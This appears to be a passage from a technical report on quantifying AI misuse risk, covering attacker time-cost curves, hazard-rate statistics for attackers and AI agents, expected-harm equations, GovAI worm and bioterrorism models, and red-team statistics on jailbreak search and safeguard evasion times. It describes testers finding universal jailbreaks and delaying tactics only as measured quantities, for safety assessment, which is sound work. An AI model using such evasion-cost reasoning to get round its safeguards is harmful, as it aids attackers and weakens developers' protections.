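### Why a mixed group's hazard falls

Suppose half of a group of attackers succeed at a constant rate of 0.20 a week and the other half at a constant rate of 0.01. No individual's odds ever change. The share who have succeeded by week t is

p(t) = 1 − 0.5 exp(−0.20t) − 0.5 exp(−0.01t)

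At the start, the average hazard is 10.5% a week. By week 10, 43 of every 50 fast attackers have succeeded, compared with 5 of every 50 slow ones, so the average hazard among those who remain is 3.5%. It falls to 1.4% by week 20 and ends up close to 1%, because nearly all the remaining attackers are slow.

No attacker in the group runs out of ideas, even after failing for 20 weeks, but an analyst who saw only the pooled curve might conclude otherwise. The plateau in the running example is an extreme case of the same effect, in which the slow group's rate is zero.

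Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in language models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. When a model makes many independent attempts at one problem, its chance of failing every time should shrink exponentially. They confirmed this for 128 mathematics problems individually. But the average failure rate across all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts.

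The reason is that a few very hard problems dominate the average once the easier ones are solved. If single-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of still having failed after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. For a single problem with a 50% success rate, the chance of still having failed after nine attempts is 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates has a particular shape near zero, with enough very hard problems. One model in their data had no such group of problems, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

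They also found that they could extrapolate better by estimating how success rates are distributed across problems and calculating the average from that, rather than extending the average curve. On simulated data, this cut the error in the power law's exponent by about a factor of ten. The equivalent for misuse would be to estimate how ability varies between attackers and build the pooled curve from individual ones, which requires more than one result from each person.

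An analyst needs to know whether the group is mixed or made up of people who tire only when extending the curve beyond the observed period, applying it to a different mix of people, or predicting what happens if conditions change partway through. For the same population over the same period, the pooled curve is correct in either case.

Clymer and colleagues do the last of these when they simulate a sudden failure of safeguards. They assume that the rate at which an attacker's probability of success grows depends only on its current level and on the assistant available. This holds in the running example, where the weekly gain with the unprotected assistant is (0.2 − p)/40, but it can fail for a mixed group. Suppose the two-speed attackers work without an assistant for ten weeks, by which time 48% have succeeded, and then get one that raises only the slow attackers' rate, to 0.05. New successes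 then come at 3.6 percentage points a week. The assumption gives 4.9, because it uses the rate for a group that had the assistant from the start, and that group had more fast attackers yet to succeed when it reached 48%. Here the assumption overestimates the rate of new successes, but it would underestimate the rate if the assistant helped only the fast attackers.

### The same argument about AI agents

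Researchers who study how AI agents handle long tasks have had a similar dispute, with better data. METR measures the length of a task by how long a person needs to do it, and records how often each agent succeeds at tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

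The hazard would be constant if a task were a chain of small steps and a failure at any one of them ended the attempt. If it is constant, the longest tasks an agent can do 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it can do half the time. METR had measured a ratio of a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He added in a footnote that, if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the hazard for the whole collection would appear to fall even if it were constant within every task.

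The following February, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He drew on a new analysis that fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans, so he concluded that the hazard probably declines as the task goes on.

The analysis also showed that the data provide little information about the ends of the curve. The log-logistic fitted only slightly better than the Weibull, but the longest task that an agent could complete with 99% reliability was one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but he said that the true figure was deeply uncertain.

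*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then proved that curves like these can't show whether the hazard declines within a task. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies a hazard of Weibull shape k. If the pooled curve is a Weibull with shape 0.6, k could be 0.6 or any larger number, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Adding more tasks would not show which, because the data include only one run of each task.

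Running the agent on the same task twice does help. If a task's difficulty is Z and its cumulative hazard is Z(t/s)^k, the chance that one run succeeds is exp(−Z(t/s)^k), and the chance that two independent runs both succeed is exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). The extra 2 has the same effect as making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k). This is true at every level of difficulty, so it is also true of the average. If S(t) is the average success rate at length t, then

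P(both runs succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the chance for one run drops to that level on a task less than twice as long, the hazard rises within tasks. If it drops to that level only on a task more than twice as long, the hazard falls.

Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data, with about 42,000 and 24,000 runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the first release, the evidence favoured a hazard that rises on average. The second release gave a similar result for most of the strongest models. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, it no longer did so for any of them.

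The conclusion depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and short and long tasks must have the same distribution of difficulty. If runs succeed or fail together for some other reason, such as a shared technical fault, the method is biased towards finding a rising hazard. The first part of a long task must also resemble a short task, but METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths. The agent data therefore only suggest a rising hazard, though they no longer support a declining one.

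### What carries over to attackers

The agent studies model when an agent fails, and their horizontal axis shows the length of different tasks. A time-cost curve instead follows one attempt over time and models when the attacker succeeds. A shape parameter of 0.6 for agents is therefore no reason to use 0.6 for attackers. A falling hazard also helps an agent on a long task, because its rate of failure drops, but hurts an attacker on a long attempt, because their rate of success drops.

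The mathematics does transfer, with "has not yet succeeded" in place of "has not yet failed". A trial in which each person makes one attempt can't show whether a falling hazard comes from people tiring or from differences between them. Two attempts per person can. In the two-speed group, 66% of people have not succeeded by week 5. If each of them makes two independent attempts at equally hard tasks, the share who fail both by week 5 is

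0.5 exp(−2 × 0.20 × 5) + 0.5 exp(−2 × 0.01 × 5) = 52%

This equals the share who would not have succeeded by week 10 in a single attempt, as expected when each person's hazard is constant. If everyone had the same ability and each person's hazard fell over time, the share would be 0.66 × 0.66, or 43.5%. Researchers could distinguish the two cases with a trial of a few hundred people.

Unlike an agent, which can start again with no memory of its first run, a volunteer who has attempted one task will usually be better at the next. This lowers the share of volunteers who fail twice, and makes a mixed group look more like a uniform one whose members tire. Researchers could limit this learning by using two quite different stand-in tasks, but someone who is quick at one may then be slow at the other, which has the same effect.

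They can also record people's characteristics before the trial. Economists have faced the same problem with unemployment, where people who have been out of work longer seem less likely to find a job. Zhao notes that they solve it using either several spells of unemployment for each person or recorded characteristics that affect the hazard. A skills test at the start of a trial would provide such a characteristic. If the test separated the fast attackers from the slow ones in the example, the analyst would see a constant hazard in each group instead of the falling hazard in the pooled data.

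Attackers are easier to study than agents in one way, because researchers can follow a single attempt from beginning to end and needn't assume that the first month of a long attempt resembles a short one. When an agent does most of the attacker's work, the analyst can also run the agent many times on the same stage and apply Zhao's method directly to that stage.

### Two opposite errors

The simplest way to extend a curve is to fit an exponential to one early result. This can overstate the risk, as the two-speed group shows. If a trial of that group ended at week 5, about 34% would have succeeded, and the fitted exponential would have a constant hazard of 8.3% a week.

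Fitting an exponential to a second group produces the opposite error. Its members must complete five steps in order. Each step takes ten weeks on average, and the chance of finishing it is constant over time, so the group's success times follow the gamma curve with n = 5 and θ = 10. Only 0.37% have succeeded by week 10, and an exponential through that point has a hazard of 0.037% a week.

| Week | Two speeds, true | Exponential fitted at week 5 | Five steps, true | Exponential fitted at week 10 |
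|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 34% | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| 10 | 48% | 57% | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| 20 | 58% | 81% | 5.3% | 0.73% |
| 50 | 70% | 98% | 56% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 82% | Over 99.9% | 97% | 3.6% |

At week 50, the first fit predicts 98% instead of the true 70% because it assumes that the people who have not yet succeeded are as capable as those who have. The second fit predicts 1.8% instead of the true 56% because it treats a group that has barely started as one with little chance of success.

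The second error is much larger, and it is more dangerous in a safety case because it makes a serious risk look negligible. It is also more likely when a route takes months and its steps depend on one another. If a trial of 100 people in the five-step group ended at week 10, it would have a 69% chance of recording no successes. The maximum-likelihood estimate of an exponential's hazard would then be zero, so the fitted curve would be zero at all times.

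Real attackers probably show both patterns, because they differ in ability and have to complete steps in order. The resulting errors are in opposite directions, but an analyst has no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A second measurement would expose both mistakes. In the two-speed group, 48% have succeeded by week 10, where the fit predicts 57%. In the five-step group, 5.3% have succeeded by week 20, where the fit predicts 0.73%. If the trial can't run longer, researchers can record how many steps each person has finished. After ten weeks in the five-step group, about 37 of 100 people will have finished no steps, 37 one step, 18 two, 6 three and 2 four or more. Those roughly 100 completed steps in 1,000 person-weeks of work are enough to estimate the rate per step to within roughly 10%. Rates 10% below and 10% above the true one give predictions of 47% and 64% for week 50, which are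 far more useful than the fit's 1.8%.

The prediction still relies on the later steps being like the earlier ones. Only about two people in 100 have even begun the fifth step by week 10, so if it is much harder than the others, or impossible for most people, the trial will hardly show it. Researchers can test this by starting some volunteers at the later steps and giving them finished work from the earlier ones. Those volunteers will not have learned from doing the earlier steps, so they may be slower than people who reached the later steps on their own.

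Evasion cost curves have the same weakness as time-cost curves. Clymer and colleagues extrapolate a smooth trendline from their testers' results, but say this is difficult enough that developers should test safeguards continuously instead of relying on the trendline. A smooth line is a particularly poor guide when a tester might find a universal jailbreak partway through, as Ben did.

For the time-cost curve itself, an analyst should fit several families of curves, keep all that pass the Kaplan-Meier check, and compare their predictions at the durations attackers are likely to reach. If the families agree at 20 weeks and disagree at 100, the fit is usable for attackers who give up by week 20. For attackers who continue longer, the analyst has to choose a family based on how the work is done. The curve should start slowly, like the gamma, if the route has many ordered steps, and its hazard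 should fall later on if attackers vary widely in skill. The analyst should estimate the plateau from evidence about which steps stop people altogether, because the early part of a curve contains almost no information about it.

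## Turning the curve into expected harm

To turn a time-cost curve into harm per year, an analyst also needs to know how long attackers persist, how many attempts they make, and how much damage a success does. Clymer and colleagues combine these in one equation:

R = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The density f describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, so f(t) dt is the share who would stop at around time t. Those attackers succeed with probability p(t), and the integral averages p(t) over all attackers.

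The uplift from a safeguarded assistant is the difference between two such values:

U = a × D × ∫₀^∞ [p_safe(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

In the published version, Clymer and colleagues mistakenly use the unsafeguarded curve instead of the baseline curve in the equation for harm without any assistant. An analyst who copied the equation would conclude that an assistant with no safeguards adds no harm, and that a safeguarded one results in less harm than having no assistant.

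### The running example in dollars

Suppose that the time attackers are willing to spend on the unnamed route follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten weeks and a minimum of zero. About one in ten of the remaining attackers then gives up each week. About 37% last longer than ten weeks, 7% longer than 26 weeks, and one in 180 longer than a year. Suppose also that there are five attempts a year and that each success does $10 billion of damage.

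Every curve in the example has the form 0.2(1 − exp(−t/τ)). If attackers persist for m weeks on average, the integral comes to

average success = 0.2 × m/(m + τ)

The safeguarded curve below is the one for Ann, the tester who has to find a new way past the safeguards for every request.

| Curve | τ in weeks | Average success | Harm per year | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 190 | 1.0% | $0.5 billion | – |
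| Unsafeguarded | 40 | 4.0% | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Safeguarded | 100 | 1.82% | $0.91 billion | $0.41 billion |

These annual figures are averages over rare events. At baseline, the five yearly attempts produce on average one success every 20 years, compared with one every five years with the unprotected assistant and one every 11 years with the safeguarded assistant.

The safeguards remove 73% of the uplift. That percentage would be the same if the experts had overestimated the number of attempts (a) or the damage (D) tenfold, because both multiply all three rows equally. A developer can therefore compare two sets of safeguards without knowing a or D, but needs both to show that harm stays below a threshold in dollars.

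An analyst who counts only attempts longer than two weeks has to change a as well as f. Excluding the shorter attempts lowers a by 18%, to about 4.1, but reduces the harm on the unsafeguarded curve by only about 2%.

### Where the curve is steep

The same average can be written in another way, with S(t) for the share of attackers still working at time t and p′(t) for the slope of the curve:

∫₀^∞ p(t) f(t) dt = ∫₀^∞ p′(t) S(t) dt

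The expected harm added each week is proportional to the curve's rise that week multiplied by the share of attackers still trying. A steep part of the curve therefore adds little harm if nearly all attackers quit before reaching it.

The next table varies only how long attackers persist. The last two columns give the uplift in percentage points of average success, and each point adds $0.5 billion a year in expected harm.

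| Mean persistence in weeks | Baseline | Unsafeguarded | Safeguarded | Uplift without safeguards | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.39% | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.00% | 4.00% | 1.82% | 3.00 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 3.48% | 10.00% | 5.71% | 6.52 | 2.24 |
| 140 | 8.48% | 15.56% | 11.67% | 7.07 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 16.81% | 19.23% | 18.18% | 2.42 | 1.38 |

If attackers persist for 40 weeks on average instead of ten, the uplift that remains after safeguards rises from $0.41 billion to $1.12 billion a year (about 2.7 times as much). Given the same red-team results, a developer with a threshold of $1 billion would release the assistant in the ten-week case and hold it back in the 40-week case.

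The uplift shrinks again when attackers persist for many years, because everyone who can succeed eventually does, with or without help. The safeguards also remove a smaller share of the uplift, falling from 75% when attackers persist for two weeks on average to 43% when they persist for 1,000 weeks.

Persistence matters even more on a route where few people succeed early. In the five-step group from the discussion of curve fitting, each step takes ten weeks on average. Increasing that group's average persistence from ten weeks to 40 raises the share who succeed from 3.1% to 33%. In the running example, the same change raises average success on the unsafeguarded curve only from 4% to 10%.

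### A long delay and the way around it

Suppose the safeguards delay each attacker once, by d weeks, and the attacker then gets full help. When persistence is exponential, attackers who outlast the delay have as much time left, on average, as they had at the start. Average success is therefore 4.0% × exp(−d/10). Only a quarter of attackers outlast a delay of 13.9 weeks, so average success falls to 1.0%. This equals the baseline, so the uplift seems to disappear.

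That calculation gives nothing to attackers who would quit before the delay ends, although they could have worked without the assistant. If each attacker takes whichever route is better for the time they have, those who would stop within about 17.6 weeks work unaided and the rest use the assistant. Average success is then 1.47%, and the uplift is $0.24 billion a year. For any single delay in this example, the corrected uplift is

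3.0 percentage points × exp(−d/7.5)

It halves with every 5.2 weeks of delay and never reaches zero.

The 1.47% figure applies to attackers who know in advance how long they will last. Attackers who had no idea, and had to commit to one route at the start, would have a 1.0% chance of success whichever route they chose. Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, so the higher figure is the cautious one.

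Single and recurring delays also differ in how much expected harm they leave when attackers last longer. When attackers last ten weeks on average, a single delay of 9.7 weeks and Ann's recurring delay both leave $0.41 billion of uplift. When attackers last 40 weeks on average, the single delay leaves $2.2 billion and the recurring one leaves $1.1 billion.

When evasion time varies between attackers, the analyst has to calculate the harm for each time and then average the results, rather than average the times first, as with the testers' curves. If we ignore the option of working unaided, a fixed delay of five weeks gives an average success probability of 2.43%. A random, exponentially distributed delay with the same mean gives 2.67%, because short delays raise the probability of success more than long delays lower it. Clymer and colleagues don't write this step out in their equation for harm.

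### How long do attackers persist?

There is very little evidence on this. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) cite a 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues that estimated the work that went into various pieces of malware. These included computer worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. ILOVEYOU (2000) took an estimated two person-weeks, Sasser (2004) two person-months, and MyDoom (2004) eight person-months.

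That is about 2, 9 and 35 weeks of work, so at least some attackers put in months. But all three worms worked, so the figures measure only how long their makers needed, and nobody knows how much longer they would have carried on. In trial terminology, these observations of willingness are censored, because success ended each attempt before the attacker gave up.

This makes successful attacks nearly useless for estimating average persistence. If persistence follows an exponential distribution, the best estimate of its mean is the total time all attackers spent divided by the number who gave up. Nobody gave up in a sample of successes, so the estimate is infinite.

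The analyst needs data on failed attempts. Court records might show how long people had been working when police arrested them, though an arrest also gives only a lower limit on how long they would have continued. People who lose interest leave no record, and they are likely to be the least persistent. A distribution based on court cases would therefore probably overstate persistence, but this would err on the side of caution for most of the range in the table above.

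Most of the distribution therefore has to come from expert judgement. An analyst can ask experts, "Of 100 people who start on this route, how many are still working after 2, 10, 26 and 52 weeks?" The answers give S(t) at those times. The experts should take particular care over the last answer. In the earlier example of 100 people who start over ten years, the five who spend a full year account for 40% of the expected successes with the unprotected assistant. An exponential distribution with a mean of ten weeks would put fewer than one person in that group.

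Experts also need to know whether their estimates should include arrests, because adding arrests to estimates that already allow for them would count the same protection twice. The simplest approach is to treat an arrest as another way for an attempt to end. Suppose attackers in the running example quit at a rate of 10% a week and police catch them at 2.5% a week. The combined rate is 12.5%, so the average attempt lasts at most eight weeks instead of ten, and the uplift with safeguards falls from $0.41 billion to $0.34 billion.

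### Counting attempts and pricing damage

Past successes are easier to count than past attempts. Halstead and Righetti found two data-damaging worms since 2009 that each did at least $1 billion of damage, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. This implies a rate of about 13% a year. This count constrains the number of attempts multiplied by their average chance of success, but neither number separately. An expert who estimates 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, should explain why there hasn't been about one success a year.

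The check is weak for rare events. In the running example, the baseline implies 0.05 successes a year, so 20 years without one would not be surprising. Even if the true rate were 0.15 a year, which corresponds to 15 attempts a year instead of five, there would be a 5% chance of no successes in 20 years.

Damage is hard to measure even after the event. According to Halstead and Righetti, witnesses and sources at a 2003 hearing in the US Congress put the cost of the SoBig worm at anywhere from $500 million to $30 billion. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti calculated about $2.6 billion by scaling up a Ukrainian minister's claim about losses in Ukraine. A 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues put the losses at $9.1 billion, with $1.8 billion at eight companies and $7.3 billion further down their supply chains. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to this study and settle on roughly $10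 billion.

Both 2017 attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions could have cost around $100 billion.

D is the average damage over all successes, including the worst. If nine successes in ten do $1 billion of damage and the tenth does $91 billion, D is $10 billion, ten times the damage of a typical success. An expert who pictures a typical attack when asked for D will give far too low an answer.

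It would also be hard to check the final estimate against later statistics. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates and puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It concludes that the data are too incomplete to directly detect an increase caused by AI. The $0.41 billion of uplift in the running example would be less than 0.1% of that total.

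Measures unrelated to the assistant can change these inputs too. Clymer and colleagues point out that a more resilient society lowers either the damage from a success or the probability of success, whether or not attackers use AI. Halving D in the running example would halve the unprotected assistant's uplift to $0.75 billion a year. It would also halve the harm attackers would cause without the assistant, which safeguards on the assistant can't reduce.

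### When easier success attracts more attackers

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts each year, spread evenly over time. But people who think they have no chance of succeeding may never start, and a capable assistant could change their minds.

If the number of attempts rises in proportion to average success, the unprotected assistant, which makes success four times as likely, raises attempts from five to 20 a year. The harm rises to $8.0 billion and the uplift to $7.5 billion, five times the original figure. With safeguards there are about nine attempts, and the uplift is $1.15 billion instead of $0.41 billion. Assuming a fixed number of attempts therefore understates both the risk and the benefit of the safeguards, which in this example prevent $6.3 billion of harm a year instead of $1.1 billion.

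The history of worms gives this idea some support. In the data set that Halstead and Righetti use, 13 of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023 happened by the end of 2004. Computers were much easier to attack in those years, and low-skilled individuals probably launched many of these worms. Email filters and automatic updates then improved, and such people almost disappeared from the record. However, the data set lists only worms that spread widely, so it can't show whether fewer people tried after 2004 or as many tried and failed.

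*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), another GovAI report, includes this effect in its estimate of the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. Its model has six inputs and no time curve. One input is the share of people who would try in a given year. When AI helps, Righetti doubles this share for people with a science degree, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million, and for the general public, from 0.01 to 0.02. He leaves it at 0.3 per million for specialists, who need the help least.

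He estimates that the number of people with the necessary skill rises 11-fold and the annual probability of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. The probability presumably rises less because most of the people who gain the skill belong to groups less inclined to try. These are one person's judgements, and the 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to almost 13%.

Newcomers may also succeed less often than existing attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes this for the hardest kinds of cyberattack, because AI draws in less skilled people and most of them fail. Suppose five newcomers a year join the five attackers in the running example, and each newcomer has a 0.1% chance of succeeding with the safeguarded assistant. Average success across all ten is 0.96%, slightly below the baseline's 1.0%, but annual harm is $0.96 billion, nearly double the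 baseline. An analyst who compared only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the assistant had made attackers less dangerous.

### What else the equation leaves out

Expected harm can be calculated without assuming that attempts are independent, because expected values add up even when events are linked. Five attempts a year with a 1.82% chance each produce 0.091 expected successes, whether they are independent or all succeed and fail together. Independent attempts have an 8.8% chance of at least one success in a year, while fully linked attempts have a 1.8% chance of five. The expected harm is $0.91 billion in both cases, provided that five successes do five times the damage of one.

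The equation fails when one attempt changes another's chance of success, as when someone shares a jailbreak or a first attack prompts everyone to improve their defences. The analyst then needs a different curve for later attempts and an estimate of how many there will be.

The assumption that the assistant affects risk only through time looks wrong for cyberattacks. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI modelled nine attack scenarios and found that AI raises risk by increasing the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, with no single factor dominating. The method in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), can account for AI's help with any of these factors.

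Small changes in the other inputs can have a large effect on uplift, because they also multiply the harm that would have happened without the assistant. If the safeguarded assistant raises both the number of attempts and the damage per success by 20%, its uplift roughly doubles, from $0.41 billion to $0.81 billion a year, and better measurements of evasion times would not reveal this increase.

The calculation so far has also assumed that persistence is unrelated to ability. In the running example, only one attacker in five could ever succeed. Suppose these capable attackers persist for 30 weeks on average and the others for five, which keeps the overall mean at ten. The average probability of success becomes 2.7% at baseline, 8.6% with the unprotected assistant and 4.6% with the safeguarded one. The uplift with safeguards is then $0.94 billion a year, more than twice the original estimate.

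How long people persist is probably linked to how likely they are to succeed, since people who are making progress have a reason to continue. Clymer and colleagues define p(t) as the probability of success given the time invested, so the equation holds if the curve at 52 weeks describes the kind of people who would spend 52 weeks. A trial that gives every volunteer the same eight weeks doesn't measure this, because it includes people who would have stopped sooner or continued longer. Researchers could ask volunteers at the start how long they would continue unpaid, or let them leave whenever they like and record who stays.

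### GovAI's worm model

Halstead and Righetti estimate harm without a time curve. Their subject is worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and give each class two probabilities. Capability is the probability that a member of the class could launch such a worm. Willingness is the probability that at least one member would launch one during the year if able. Multiplying the two gives pᵢ, the probability of an attack from class i, and the expected damage from the first attack of the year is

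[1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)] × damage

The calculation stops at the first attack because that attack would change the odds of the next, either by pushing defenders to improve security or by inspiring imitators. This avoids having to model how one attack affects another, but it leaves out the harm from all later attacks.

The main obstacle to such a worm is what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used systems without the victim doing anything. This table gives the median estimates for willingness and for the ability to develop an elite exploit with 12 months of effort. In each cell, the first number is their own estimate, the second comes from cybersecurity experts and the third from superforecasters.

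| Attacker | Willing to launch a worm | Able to develop the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

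Help from AI could matter so much because the people most willing to launch a worm are the least able to. An individual professional would also have to complete the rest of the worm, which the two authors give an 8% chance. Multiplying their median estimates gives an annual probability of about 0.007% for this class. If AI raised the 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, the annual probability would be 1.7%.

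The 25% comes from the scenario given to respondents, in which a study finds that access to the best AI models enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. The default scenario assumes that anyone can download the models and that there are no safeguards.

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, and those who took part received about $700 each on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first round in July and August 2025. The estimates in the table come from a second round that winter, which thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered. Respondents read a 16-page version of the report that left out its authors' estimates, to avoid biasing their answers. Unlike respondents in a Delphi study, they couldn't discuss their answers with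 one another. The experts were people who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts.

The model implies that the scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. Survey respondents also estimated the total risk directly. The median expert put the probability of at least one worm doing $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% in the scenario, 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the baseline.

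Estimates of annual damage from all worms were much higher. The median expert expected $15 billion at baseline and $67 billion in the scenario, while the median superforecaster expected $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find these baselines implausible, since the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya averages about $1 billion a year since 2009. Respondents agreed far more closely on how many times greater the damage would be in the scenario than on the dollar amounts.

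This model includes time only at fixed values. Asking what a hacker could do in three months, or in 12, gives one point on their time-cost curve. Nobody asked how many hackers would spend three months on a worm that might never work, and someone who would gladly release a finished worm may not be willing to build one. The report describes this class of hacker by what one person can do in several weeks with up to $10,000, so three months may be more than most of them would spend.

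The model also has no input for the number of attackers in a class, and it treats everyone in a class as equally capable. This is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which a quarter of them succeed. The respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals, so a quarter would be at least 2,500 people. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

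For a developer deciding about safeguards, the lack of a time curve is a bigger drawback. The survey asked how the risk would change if companies kept their models behind an interface with refusals and protection against jailbreaks. The median respondents in both groups expected a lower risk than with open release, mostly because of the effect on less skilled attackers, but they disagreed widely about how much lower. If a red team then reported that evasion took 100 hours, the risk model couldn't convert that number into a change in risk, so the experts would have to guess again.

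Separate classes of attacker are worth borrowing, though. A developer could give each class its own number of attempts, damage, curve and persistence, and add up the results:

R = Σᵢ aᵢ × Dᵢ × ∫₀^∞ pᵢ(t) fᵢ(t) dt

This would let newcomers differ from existing attackers, and let persistent people be more capable. It would also require many more inputs from experts, and some will be poor. Estimates of the probability that any team of ten experienced hackers would launch a worm ranged from 4% to 90%, and those estimates didn't cover how long the hackers would keep trying.

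## Stating how uncertain the curve is

In the running example, the safeguarded assistant adds $0.41 billion of expected harm a year, below a threshold of $1 billion. But that figure rests on estimates that could each be far off, so the developer also needs to know how likely the true figure is to exceed the threshold.

A time-cost curve may be uncertain because the trial had too few participants or too few successes, because the curve extends past the last week anyone observed, or because the participants differ from the people who would attempt serious harm. Recruiting more volunteers helps if the trial was too small, but not if volunteers don't resemble attackers, so the analyst should deal with each problem separately.

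### When nobody succeeds

Suppose a red team works for N hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour independently has the same small chance λ of success, the probability of finding none is exp(−λN). This probability falls to 5% when λ is about 3/N. At any higher rate, the team would have had a greater than 95% chance of at least one success, so 3/N is the 95% upper limit on the rate. After 3,000 hours without a success, the limit is one success per 1,000 hours.

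Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for counts, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to sets of harmful requests. If a model answers none of 520 requests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the model would still answer none of the 520 requests 59% of the time.

Even if the rate is at most one success per 1,000 hours, a long attempt can have a substantial chance of success. At that rate, an attacker who searches for ten weeks (400 hours) has a 33% chance of finding a jailbreak. For the roughly 1,000 hours that bounty participants spent on Claude Fable 5, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 70%.

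These limits also assume a constant hazard. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, recommends that assumption for the long middle part of a product's life, when early failures and wear are not a concern. According to NASA slides (2023) on testing electronics, the estimate is still an upper bound if the true failure rate is falling. With safeguards, the danger is that the hazard rises, because a tester who has studied a system for 400 hours may be more likely than a newcomer to break it in the next hour.

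Suppose nobody can break a system in their first 100 hours, and that the hazard is 1% an hour after that. If 300 people each try for ten hours, none of them will succeed, even though they spend 3,000 hours in total. One person who works for 500 hours has a 98% chance of success. Schenkelberg (2017) describes the mistake of treating pooled hours as equivalent to one person's hours as it occurs in product testing, where people think that adding another unit to a 1,000-hour test shows how the product will perform over a further 1,000 hours of use.

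The table shows what an analyst can conclude from 3,000 hours without a success, with no assumption about the hazard.

| Testers | Hours each | 95% upper limit on the share of such testers who would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 1.0% within 10 hours |
| 30 | 100 | 9.5% within 100 hours |
| 6 | 500 | 39% within 500 hours |

Only the last row includes testers who worked for as long as 500 hours, and its limit is weak because it comes from six people. If one in 20 testers is talented enough to break the system, a team of six has a 74% chance of including no such person. A red team therefore needs some long efforts as well as many short ones.

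Kaur also warns against counting attempts as independent when they aren't. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial. Requests written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent requests. If 100 requests are split evenly among four templates, and the correlation within each template is 0.1, the effective sample size is 100/(1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 29.

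### What 75 people can show

In the Active Site laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core workflow. The exact 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 1.4% to 12.8%. If the true rate were 1.4%, four or more of the 77 would succeed only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 12.8%, four or fewer would succeed only 2.5% of the time. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the workflow, which gives an interval of 2.2% to 14.7%.

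The ratio of the two rates is even less certain, because both are uncertain. With x₁ successes among n₁ people and x₂ among n₂, an approximate 95% interval comes from dividing and multiplying the observed ratio by

exp(1.96 × √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂))

For this trial, that factor is 3.6. The observed ratio is 0.79, so the interval runs from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more accurate method and got 0.24 to 2.62, so the upper end is 11 times the lower one.

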